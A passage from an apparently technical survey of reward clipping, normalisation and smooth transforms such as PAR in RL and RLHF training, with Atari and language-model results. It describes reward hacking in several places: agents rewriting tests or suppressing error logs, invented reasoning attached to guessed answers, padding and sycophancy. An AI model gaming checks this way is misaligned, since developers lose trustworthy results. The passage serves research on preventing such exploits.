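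| Reward used in training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correct final answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Plus unmodified process reward | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Plus clipped process reward | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Plus Delta process reward | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Plus both methods | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The result for the unmodified process reward comes from the first of five passes through the data, because accuracy got worse later. Clipping prevented the collapse, but adding the process reward then improved little on the final-answer reward alone. The gains are about a point either way, too small to rank the two methods on one model. Across six Qwen models, combining the two methods improved on the final-answer reward in almost every comparison.

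*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) uses a similar design with a different measure of progress. It rewards the change in average accuracy from one step to the next, because average accuracy itself is never negative and so cannot penalise a useless step. Most of these changes are zero, which gives the policy little to learn from, so the method also looks a few steps ahead for a larger change.

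Neither kind of correction fixes the process reward model. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes evidence that these models give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same. The extra score can stay below a per-step cap, just as the extra reward for padding does when whole answers are scored.

### Cheats that earn the maximum reward

Many training runs for coding and mathematics use a verifiable reward, which a program computes by running tests or checking a final answer. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the policy finds a way to pass without doing the task, it receives the same reward as it would for actually solving it.

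When a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0, a cap of 1 or more changes nothing. A cap of 0.5 halves the reward for every pass, whether genuine or exploited, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling $\beta$. Under GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the halving, so the advantages stay the same.

Capping a reward model's score can at best give an exploit the same reward as a good honest answer. A pass-or-fail reward already scores the two equally, so the optimal policy keeps the base policy's ratio of cheats to honest passes. Suppose the base policy solves a problem honestly in 1% of attempts and cheats in 0.5%. Under strong optimisation, a third of the optimal policy's solutions are cheats. If the base policy solves a harder problem honestly in 0.01% of attempts and still cheats in 0.5%, cheats make up 98% of the optimal policy's solutions.

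A cap can have an effect when the reward gives partial credit. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, a genuine but buggy solution might earn 0.8 and one that exploits the tests 1.0. A cap of 0.8 gives both the same reward, but it also removes the incentive to fix the remaining bugs.

Wang and colleagues describe several forms of this cheating. An agent told to make software pass its tests may rewrite the tests or suppress the error log. In mathematics, a policy may guess the answer and attach invented reasoning. A program that checks only the answer cannot distinguish this from a real derivation. The survey does not show how often these exploits occur.

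Yang and colleagues measured overoptimisation under a bounded reward in their medical checklist experiment, though the policy exploited a weak grader and did not rewrite any tests.

Shapira and colleagues regard a verifiable reward that favours bad behaviour as a specification failure, because a correct checker should tell good outcomes from bad ones. On that view, the fix is to improve the checker, for example with tests that the policy can't read or edit.

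### Prompts on which only exploits reach the cap

A reward cap protects against exploits when honest answers score high enough to reach it. They may fall short on a difficult prompt, or when the reward model gives a low score to an unwelcome honest answer, such as a correction or an admission of ignorance.

Suppose the best honest answers to a prompt score 3, an exploit scores 12 and the cap is 5. If the base policy produces the exploit once for every million of these honest answers, the formula for the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.1$ gives almost 500 exploits for each of them after training.

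The policy gradient pushes the policy in the same direction. If honest answers average 2, the expected clipped reward rises above 3 once more than a third of responses are exploits. Even the best honest answers then have a negative advantage, so training makes them less likely.

Shapira and colleagues point out that a few very high-scoring responses can reverse the direction of drift as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose corrections always score 2, while 99% of agreeing answers score 1 and the most flattering 1% reach a cap of 5. Agreeing answers average only 1.04, so weak optimisation reduces sycophancy. As optimisation strengthens and $\beta$ falls below about 0.7, the flattering answers outweigh the rest and sycophancy rises above its starting level. An engineer who checks the policy early in training would therefore see sycophancy falling, even though it would later rise.

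The case for this failure is theoretical. Zheng and colleagues, Fu and colleagues, and *ODIN* did not sort their prompts by whether an honest answer could reach the cap. The risk is probably highest when a single cap covers prompts with very different zero points, or when small changes in wording shift the reward model's score too much.

Before training, engineers can check whether the cap is too high by sampling responses from the base policy and reading the ones that reach the cap. If none of those responses to a prompt are honest answers, the cap is too high for that prompt. The check can miss exploits that the base policy almost never produces, so finding no responses that reach the cap does not rule them out.

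### Why no cap is safe for every policy

A general guarantee would require that raising the clipped reward never lowers the true objective. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost never possible. They call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected rewards under the two functions. Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then improves one and worsens the other. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

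On the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them has the same expected value for every policy or both rank all policies in the same order. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions. A language model with a maximum response length fits this assumption if each state is the text so far and each action is the next token.

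The condition is so strict that capping a perfect reward can violate it. Suppose the responses A, B and C have true values of 0, 3 and 10, and the reward model scores them correctly. A cap of 5 changes the rewards to 0, 3 and 5.

| Policy | True value | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Half A, half C | 5 | 2.5 |
| Always B | 3 | 3 |
| Always C | 10 | 5 |

Moving from the mixed policy to "always B" raises the clipped reward and lowers the true value, so the pair is hackable. The harm is limited because "always C" is still the best policy under both measures.

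The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning some policy together with every small variation of it, so considering only good policies does not avoid it. Skalse and colleagues show that it applies to the set of policies whose proxy reward is within any fixed distance of the maximum, and to the set of almost deterministic policies. The same argument covers the set of policies within a given KL divergence of the base policy, so a KL penalty does not restore the guarantee, although it can reduce the loss of true value.

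Finite sets of policies are an exception, because any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. For example, the clipped reward ranks "always A", "always B" and "always C" in the same order as the true value does. But a given clipped reward may still fail on a finite set. If the set also included a policy that always produces an exploit with a true value of −1 and a score of 12, the cap would reduce that policy's reward to 5, which is still more than "always B" earns.

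In practice, a cap only has to be safe for the policies that training reaches. Skalse and colleagues accept much of this argument, calling their definition arguably too strict and stressing that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. Their theorem may not cover the policies that one neural network can represent. A network with a few billion parameters can produce only a small subset of all possible next-token policies, and that subset need not contain an open region. For infinite policy sets without an open region, the paper gives one example that allows an unhackable pair and another that does not.

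Nobody knows in advance which policies training will reach, so Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating the trained policy before deployment. WebGPT answers more than doubled in length under ordinary PPO, which suggests that some exploits are easy to reach. A short run can also give a misleading result. When Gao and colleagues normalised the process reward instead of clipping it, greedy accuracy was 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five.

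## What clipping costs and why many training runs omit it

A cap that stops an exploit also limits what the policy can learn from legitimate answers. Researchers first encountered this problem in video games, well before RLHF.

### Clipping in Atari games

DeepMind's early game-playing agents used one learning algorithm, with the same settings, for many Atari games. Some games award single points and others award hundreds at a time, so a learning rate that suits one game can be far too large for another. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes changing every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, while leaving rewards of zero unchanged. This limited the size of the training errors, so one learning rate could work across all seven games in the study. According to the paper, clipping could also hurt the agent's performance because the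 agent can't distinguish between rewards of different sizes.

Clipping rewards to a maximum of 1 can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose an agent can shoot at a near target worth 10 points, which it hits half the time, or a distant target worth 100 points, which it hits one time in five. The near target earns 5 points per shot on average and the distant one earns 20, so the distant target is the better choice. Clipping reduces both rewards to 1, so the averages become 0.5 and 0.2, and training favours the near target because the agent hits it more often, even though it earns fewer points.

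Clipping also erases differences in reward size in real games. In Ms. Pac-Man a dot is worth 10 points and a cherry 100, and *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that clipping turns both into 1. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw, where the reward is the number of pins that fall. With clipping, any policy that always knocks over at least one pin is optimal.

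*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) says that reward clipping causes aliasing. Rewards of 1 and 1,000 look identical to the agent, even if they come from very different game situations.

### Training on unclipped scores

Despite these problems, clipping worked well on Atari overall, and simply removing it made training worse, so researchers looked for other ways to handle large rewards.

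*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) proposed Pop-Art, a method for training an agent on unclipped rewards. The agent predicts the total future reward of each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Pop-Art rescales the targets for these predictions to have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1 before training on them.

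The mean and standard deviation change as the agent improves, so Pop-Art also adjusts the network's last layer to keep predictions the same in the original units. For example, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, an output of 2 represents a prediction of 20. If the mean rises to 15 and the standard deviation to 10, the adjusted output is 0.5, which still represents 20.

On 32 of 57 Atari games, the Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped agent. The median difference in score was 0.4%, but the mean was 34%. Scores rose sharply in some games and fell sharply in others. In Ms. Pac-Man, where a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, the clipped agent treated ghosts and pellets alike, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

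In Time Pilot, the clipped agent scored higher in the long run than the Pop-Art agent. The Pop-Art agent went straight for the valuable mothership and advanced quickly to the next level, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved, which was safer. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly attribute the result to both agents giving little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away. Clipping happened to compensate for this weakness, so it can sometimes improve performance on the true objective even though it distorts the reward.

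These agents did not use policy gradients. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) extended the method to IMPALA, a policy-gradient algorithm that also trains a critic, and trained one network to play all 57 games. The table gives the network's median score across games, where 0% is random play and 100% is human performance.

| Agent | Trained on clipped rewards | Trained on unclipped rewards |
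|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

(The paper's text gives 101% for the last figure.) Without normalisation, removing the clip ruined training, probably because the games with the largest scores dominated the updates. With normalisation, clipping made little difference to the median. Normalisation also helped when the rewards were already clipped, because some games give rewards much more often than others and clipping doesn't correct for that.

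In a more recent experiment, Pop-Art normalisation helped when rewards were very large but not when they were very small. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested A2C, another policy-gradient method with a critic, on a simple game called Catch. When rewards were 1,000 times their normal size, A2C scored 0.002 without Pop-Art and 0.996 with it. At the normal size, it scored 0.993 without Pop-Art and 0.975 with it. At a thousandth of the normal size, both versions played almost at random.

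### Compressing large totals

Pohlen and colleagues kept the original rewards and compressed the agent's predictions of total future reward, using the function

$$h(z) = \text{sign}(z)\big(\sqrt{|z|+1} - 1\big) + 0.01z$$

The compression turns 10 into about 2.4 and 100 into about 10. Large totals shrink a lot but keep their order. The algorithm reverses the compression before it adds each new reward, so the rewards are still summed in their original units. If actions have deterministic outcomes, the best policy stays the same.

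When outcomes depend on chance, compression can still change the agent's choice. The table shows the average reward per shot for the two targets, including a version in which the distant target is harder to hit.

| Target | Original reward | Clipped reward | Compressed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points, hit 50% of the time | 5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 100 points, hit 20% of the time | 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
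| 100 points, hit 10% of the time | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

At a 20% hit rate, the agent still makes the right choice under compression but not under clipping. At 10%, it chooses the near target under both, even though the distant one still earns twice as many points. Compression makes the agent too cautious about gambles, but it distorts the choice less than clipping does.

In a test on six games, removing the compression left training stable but made performance much worse. Pop-Art also did worse than compression in this setup. Pohlen and colleagues suggest that Pop-Art's running statistics adapted too slowly, because the training data included recordings of an expert player, which contained large rewards from the start.

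The full agent scored 216.3 in the real Bowling game, compared with 30.0 for Rainbow, an earlier agent, and 35.2 for random play. Rainbow used clipped rewards, so its low score is consistent with the problem with the pins. But the full agent also learned from the expert's games, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping.

According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), compression became the dominant way to train on unclipped Atari rewards, and Agent57, then the leading agent, used it. In *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, de la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2018) applied compression to A3C, a policy-gradient method, and reported better performance.

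Clipping remained in use in Atari research. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) warn in *Return-based Scaling* that it can make the best policy impossible to reach. Yet one version of their agent learned five sets of predictions from clipped rewards and five from unclipped ones, then chose between them for each episode based on which seemed likely to score highest.

### Clipping in standard PPO code

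Reward clipping also became part of common PPO code, often without much attention. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) lists nine additions to the basic algorithm in OpenAI's widely used implementation, including one that clips rewards, usually at ±5 or ±10.

Together, the additions raised PPO's average score on a simulated two-legged walking task from 2,735 to 3,292. But Engstrom and colleagues had only enough computing power to test four of the additions in every combination, and reward clipping was not one of them, so their results don't show whether clipping helped.

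The study also includes PPO-NoClip, an algorithm that removes policy-ratio clipping but, despite its name, still clips rewards. Its good results therefore don't show how well training works with unclipped rewards.

### Good and excellent answers

In language model training, clipping removes the incentive to improve an answer once its score reaches the cap. Suppose the cap is 5, a good answer scores 6 and an excellent one scores 9. Both get a reward of 5. If the base policy writes one excellent answer for every ten good ones, the optimal policy keeps that ratio, however weak the KL penalty is. Without a cap, and with a KL coefficient of $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy would write about two excellent answers for every good one.

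Clipping can make the policy much worse if the reward model is accurate. In the earlier calculation with no reward errors, lowering the cap from 4 to 1 reduced the mean true value from 4.23 to 1.53. *ODIN* reports a similar effect in its experiments, where a cap of 1 hindered learning.

But clipping does less harm if the reward model can't reliably rank the best answers anyway, as Fu and colleagues' results suggest. Giving those answers the same score loses some information, but also removes errors the policy could exploit.

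The harm from clipping also tends to grow during training. Early on, few responses reach the cap, so most differences in quality still affect the reward. As the policy improves, more of its honest answers reach the cap, and it stops learning from differences in quality between them when the remaining improvements are hardest to find.

### A weaker learning signal

A cap can slow learning even before every response reaches it, because it reduces the variance of the rewards. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study how this variance affects training speed. For a single prompt, they define reward variance as

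$$\text{Var}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)])^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses from the policy. The second form measures how far apart the reward model's scores usually are for responses that the policy is likely to write.

Clipping can't increase this variance. It either leaves the gap between two scores unchanged or shrinks it, so the average squared gap can't grow.

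Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$, where Var is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting this variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time, and training could slow down by more because the result is only a lower bound. The bound holds however accurately the reward model ranks responses, because a correct ranking provides little signal if all the scores are nearly equal.

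To test this, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several reward functions, using a larger reward model's score as the true objective. One function ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them similar scores, with a variance of 0.111. Five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.314 and 0.630 but were only 59% to 66% accurate on the policy's own responses. Training with the perfectly accurate function raised the true objective much more slowly than training with less accurate ones.

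The team made this function by squeezing the scores together, which kept their order. A cap can do more damage, because it also erases the order of saturated responses. If a share $p$ of responses is saturated and the rest all score $u$, the variance is

$$p(1-p)(c-u)^2$$

With $c = 4$ and $u = 2$, the variance is 1 when half of the responses are saturated, 0.36 when 90% are, and about 0.04 when 99% are. Razin and colleagues' proof builds on an earlier result that, at any point in training, the reward gradient vanishes along with the variance.

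Removing some of the variance helps training. In the earlier batch with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 12, a cap of 4 reduces the variance from 19.25 to 1.25, but almost all of the reduction comes from the exploit, and the variance among the three honest answers stays at 0.67. A cap of 2 reduces the variance among the honest answers to 0.22, which slows useful learning.

High reward variance doesn't guarantee good results either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models across several policies. The one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but because it was inaccurate, it did not produce larger gains in the true objective. A cap that lowers the variance of such a reward model may do more good than harm.

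GRPO's normalisation can restore the size of the updates after clipping, but not the differences between saturated responses.

### Bad and disastrous answers

A lower limit on the reward removes the distinction between bad answers and much worse ones. With a limit of −2, an unhelpful answer that scores −3 and a dangerous one that scores −12 both get a reward of −2, so training discourages them equally.

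Clipping can make training favour a risky style of answer over a safe one. Suppose safe answers always score 1. Risky answers score 2 in 90% of cases, but the other 10% contain a serious mistake and score −12, and the policy can't predict which ones will go wrong.

| Style | Average score | Average reward with a lower limit of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bold | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The limit switches training from favouring cautious answers to favouring bold ones, even though one in ten of the bold answers contains a serious mistake. Kwa and colleagues' share-trading agent is an extreme case of the same problem, because it has no incentive to avoid ruin once its losses are clipped.

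A one-sided cap on high scores preserves the difference between bad and disastrous answers, but the critic must still fit very low scores. Engineers can also set the lower limit much further from typical scores than the upper one, which keeps most of this difference and still bounds the critic's errors. Symmetric clipping doesn't allow this because one number sets both limits.

### Why the cap is hard to set

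A good cap has to be low enough that both honest answers and exploits reach it, but high enough to preserve useful differences between honest answers. These requirements may conflict on a single prompt. Across many prompts, there may be no single cap that satisfies both, because the reward model's zero point varies from prompt to prompt.

A cap that works for one reward model may not suit another. Suppose scores are normally distributed and the cap is 5. If a reward model's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, only about one response in 3.5 million reaches the cap. If another model's scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, about 31% do.

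Changing the policy also changes how many responses reach the cap. If a better base policy raises the second model's mean score from 4 to 6, about 69% of responses reach the same cap before training begins. Razin and colleagues prove that reward variance also depends on the policy, since the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. Engineers therefore can't judge a reward model, or a cap on it, without considering the policy they want to train.

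The best reward limit may vary widely between tasks. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of settings for PPO-NoClip on three simulated robot tasks. The chosen reward limits were ±30 for a two-legged walker, ±10 for a humanoid and ±2.5 for a one-legged hopper. The largest is 12 times the smallest, even though the code also normalised the rewards. Other settings changed at the same time, so the search doesn't show how much the limit itself mattered.

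Engineers could set a separate cap for each prompt, for example at a fixed margin above the base policy's typical score. This accounts for the shifting zero point, but they first have to generate and score several base-policy responses to every training prompt. They also have to choose the margin, and the reward curve doesn't show what it should be.

### Why engineers leave clipping out

Many engineers first consider clipping to stabilise training, which normalisation can do without a cap. Reward normalisation is older than RLHF for chatbots. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which trained game-playing agents on human comparisons, normalised the learned reward to a standard deviation of 0.05, which let the team reuse the settings that had worked with the games' real scores. Razin and colleagues also put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing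 them.

Normalisation is a poor substitute for clipping when the aim is to prevent exploitation. It doesn't change the order of the scores, and Fu and colleagues' policy collapsed under running normalisation. An engineer who removes the cap because normalisation has stabilised training may therefore lose protection against exploitation.

Other runs use verifiable rewards, which are already bounded, so a cap adds little. As more training uses such rewards, fewer runs need a separate cap. Methods without a critic, such as GRPO, also gain less from clipping because they have no value predictions for an extreme score to distort.

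Some teams prefer to improve the reward model instead of clipping, which can remove an exploit without hiding differences between good answers. *ODIN*'s length-independent reward is one example, though it did not prevent the collapse in Fu and colleagues' setup.

Razin and colleagues' experiments suggest that training the reward model on responses from the policy it will score also helps. A reward model trained only on pairs from the starting policy was 66.0% accurate on that policy's responses, compared with 58.7% for one trained on none of those pairs. Its reward variance was also about twice as high (0.630 versus 0.314). Reward models that were accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's own tended to cause overoptimisation. However, collecting new comparisons costs far more than adding a cap.

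Finally, some runs clip or don't clip because of a default setting. The PPO code that Engstrom and colleagues examined clipped rewards by default. RLHF libraries such as DeepSpeed-Chat, TRL, OpenRLHF and verl have their own settings, which can change between releases, so engineers need to check the code of the version they have installed. Option names can be confusing, because a setting called "clip range" often controls policy-ratio clipping rather than reward clipping.

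A more direct check is to log the share of scores that fall outside the limits. If the share stays at zero, the clip has no effect. If it is high and the clipped responses are mostly honest answers of different quality, the clip is removing reward differences that the policy could have learned from.

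## Smooth limits and discrete rewards as alternatives to a hard clip

A hard clip gives every score above a threshold the same reward and preserves the differences between lower scores. Smooth limits flatten high scores gradually, so some of the differences between them remain. Discrete rewards put similar scores into groups and give each group a single reward, which keeps only the differences between groups.

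### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues propose a smooth limit that they call Preference as Reward (PAR). The base policy answers the same prompt, the reward model scores this reference answer too, and the reward for the policy's answer is

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that people would prefer the policy's answer to the reference answer. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 when the two answers have the same score.

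Subtracting the reference score makes the arbitrary zero irrelevant, because an offset shared by every answer to a prompt cancels out. If the reference answer scores 1 and another answer scores 3, PAR gives the other answer a reward of 0.88, and it gives the same reward if the scores are 101 and 103.

The sigmoid then limits the reward for a large lead. The table compares PAR with a hard cap of 5 on the same lead.

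| Lead over the reference | PAR reward | Gain from one more point | Reward with a hard cap | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.072 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.004 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00003 | 5 | 0 |

The hard cap rewards each of the first five points equally and gives nothing for points beyond them. PAR adds less reward for each successive point, and increasing a lead from 5 to 10 adds only 0.0066.

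Even these small gains can matter when the KL penalty is weak. At Fu and colleagues' standard weight of 0.005, the odds of an exploit with a lead of 10 over an honest answer with a lead of 5 rise by a factor of 3.8 under the formula for the optimal policy. If the honest answer has a lead of only 2, the factor is about 22 billion, whereas a hard cap of 2 on the lead would have given both answers the same reward. PAR can therefore fail like a cap that is too high when exploits build a much larger lead than honest answers can.

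PAR's curve also flattens rather late. Its slope is still 64% of its maximum at a lead of 1.4 points, beyond which the reward model's implied probabilities became unreliable.

Fu and colleagues tried several other curves, including $\sigma(3(z-3))$, where $z$ is the lead. It is almost flat at a lead of zero, where training starts, and steepest at a lead of 3. With this curve, the win rate rose more slowly at first, and the policy overoptimised later.

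Sigmoid-like curves consistently gave lower win rates when applied to the raw, uncentred score than when applied to the lead, probably because the raw score's zero point is arbitrary. If typical answers score 6, a sigmoid of the raw score starts at 0.998, where its slope is a hundredth of PAR's starting slope.

By default, PAR averages the reward over ten reference answers per prompt, but a single answer worked about as well. The main extra work is therefore generating and scoring one base-policy answer for each prompt.

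### Log-sigmoid and min-max scaling

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues proposed a related transform in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). As Fu and colleagues describe it, the reward is

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}^{(0.85)}\big)$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}^{(0.85)}$ is the 85th percentile of a normal distribution fitted to the reference answers' scores. The reward approaches zero for high scores but has no lower limit. Five points above the reference level it is −0.007, and ten points below it is about −10.

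The transform was meant for combining several rewards, where this asymmetry is useful. An answer that does very badly on one reward can't make up for it by doing extremely well on another, because no transformed reward can rise above zero.

Min-max scaling uses the lowest and highest scores so far:

$$\tilde r = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

At any moment this scaling is linear, so it preserves the relative size of every difference in reward, including an exploit's lead. Its protection comes from the widening range, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as a larger KL weight. With a KL weight of 0.005, a range of 8 points is equivalent to using the unscaled reward with a weight of 0.04, and a range of 28 points is equivalent to a weight of 0.14.

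A single outlier can distort min-max scaling for the rest of the run, because the range never shrinks after it widens. If scores normally lie between −4 and 4, a 2-point improvement raises the scaled reward by 0.25. After one score of 96, the same improvement raises it by only 0.02.

The three methods treat very bad answers differently. In the earlier example, cautious answers always scored 1, while bold answers scored 2 in 90% of cases and −12 in the other 10%. The table uses a reference level of 1 for PAR and the log-sigmoid, and a range of −12 to 2 for min-max scaling.

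| Method | Average reward, cautious | Average reward, bold |
|---|---|---|
| PAR | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Log-sigmoid | −0.69 | −1.58 |
| Min-max scaling | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Like the lower limit of −2, PAR favours the bold style, because the sigmoid is also flat at the bottom. An answer 5 points below the reference and one 13 points below it both get almost no reward. The log-sigmoid and min-max scaling both favour the cautious style.

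### Results on one model

Fu and colleagues compared these methods in the Gemma2-2B experiment where the running clip collapsed. The win rates below are AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rates, which adjust for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |
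| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |

The log-sigmoid's win rate was 53.8% before the length adjustment, so its apparent advantage over the base policy on this benchmark may come from longer answers. The gap between PAR and min-max scaling is small for a comparison with one checkpoint per method. But during a second pass through the training data, the win rate fell with min-max scaling and stayed high with PAR.

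These results don't separate the effect of the shape of PAR's curve from the effect of its scale. PAR's slope is never more than a quarter, so a KL weight of 0.005 restrains the policy as much as a weight of 0.02 or more would with the original scores. At a lead of 5, the equivalent weight is about 0.75. Fu and colleagues found that a larger KL weight improved the win rate, so some of PAR's benefit may come from a stronger effective penalty. Scale can't be the whole explanation, because a sigmoid of the raw score has the same range and did much worse.

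According to the paper, PAR has a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less. The reward curve levels off while the win rate is still high, which gives engineers a signal to stop. A team that already evaluates its checkpoints often and keeps the best one has less to gain from PAR.

### Training with and without a critic

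In later experiments with four base models, Fu and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to judge the policies' answers against the base policy's. To check its judgments, two of the paper's authors judged 200 comparisons from a PAR run themselves. Their judgments gave the policy win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from GPT-5-nano.

PPO and A2C train a critic, while GRPO does not. The table summarises the win rates with unclipped rewards and with PAR.

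| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Unclipped declined, PAR kept improving | Unclipped fell to 40%, PAR stayed near 74% | Both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Unclipped fell to zero, PAR stable | Unclipped fell to zero, PAR improved slightly | Both declined slightly late in training |
| Llama3.1-8B | Unclipped collapsed, PAR stayed above 60% | Both stable | Unclipped ended near 52%, PAR near 62% |
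| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improved | Both stable with little improvement | Unclipped ended near 84%, PAR near 81% |

Unclipped training failed in five of the eight settings with a critic and clearly declined in only one of the four without one. PAR helped most where training with a critic had failed, which fits Fu and colleagues' hypothesis that much of PAR's benefit comes from a more stable critic.

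Llama3.1-8B doesn't fit this pattern. It overoptimised under GRPO but stayed stable under A2C, so a critic is evidently not necessary for overoptimisation. The exception may be due to the policy's learning rate, which was 20 times higher under GRPO than under A2C. Gemma2-9B gives a cleaner comparison because PPO and GRPO used the same policy learning rate and training length. Without clipping, its win rate fell to zero under PPO but only slightly under GRPO.

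GRPO's normalisation may also explain PAR's smaller effect, because it can undo a gradual limit on the reward. In a group of four answers with leads of 5, 5, 5 and 6, the PAR rewards are 0.993, 0.993, 0.993 and 0.998. GRPO divides by their tiny standard deviation, so the last answer gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as without PAR. A hard cap of 5 on the lead would make the four rewards equal, so all the advantages would be zero and normalisation couldn't restore the difference.

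Fu and colleagues' bound on the variance of the return, $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, adds little to the case for PAR. The bound is one million at the $\gamma = 0.999$ they used in the Gemma2-2B comparison, while the variance of a single PAR reward can't exceed 0.25. It is loose because it allows every token to earn a reward close to 1, when only the last token receives the PAR reward. It also applies equally to a hard clip at ±1 if the KL penalties are small, so it gives no reason to prefer a smooth curve.

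The experiments also included direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. DPO doesn't use a reward during training, so there is nothing to clip. With Llama3.1-8B, it reached about 74%, compared with 62% for PAR under GRPO. DPO also beat both A2C and GRPO with Gemma2-9B, but PPO with PAR did better with Gemma2-2B. On this kind of dataset, an engineer should try DPO before tuning a reward limit.

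### Oversensitive reward models

PAR still rewards small differences between answers, most strongly near the reference score. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these differences are spurious. They call a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good answers.

They measure this with two probabilities. With $u$ for an answer's true quality and $\varepsilon$ for the largest score gap that still counts as a tie, they are

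$$\text{discriminative ability} = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

$$\text{specificity} = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. Common benchmarks mostly measure sensitivity, so a reward model can do well on them and still be oversensitive.

One example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Novak Djokovic won the men's singles and Robert Farah won the men's doubles, so both are correct. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gives Djokovic −1.3 but Farah −19.3, which is lower than the −18.8 it gives Jack Sock, a wrong answer. At a tolerance of 3 points, the model's discriminative ability on this prompt is 83.3%, but its specificity is only 25%.

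A cap can't fix these scores. It would have to be −19.3 or lower to make Djokovic and Farah tie, and then Sock would tie with them too. Discretisation, which groups neighbouring scores, has the same limitation, because any group that contains both Djokovic and Farah must also contain Sock. It can remove false differences between correct answers only where no wrong answer scores between them.

In its simplest version, the theoretical case for discretisation assumes that answers are either good or bad and that reward errors are too small for a bad answer to outscore a good one. If the errors are uniformly distributed and as large as this assumption allows, the discriminative ability is $1-\varepsilon^2/2$ and the specificity is $\varepsilon(2-\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance as a share of the gap between the average good and bad scores. A tolerance of 0.1 gives a discriminative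 ability of 99.5% and a specificity of 19%. The average of the two is at most 83.3% at any tolerance, while a single threshold halfway between the average good and bad scores gives 100% on both.

### Grouping scores by their uncertainty

In practice nobody knows where the threshold should be, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate which scores are too close to tell apart. They score each answer four times with Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off a small part of the reward model's network (2% in their experiments). They use the spread of the four scores, $\hat\sigma$, as a measure of uncertainty.

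For two answers whose scores differ by $d$, the method calculates the probability that the true gap is smaller than a chosen $\Delta$:

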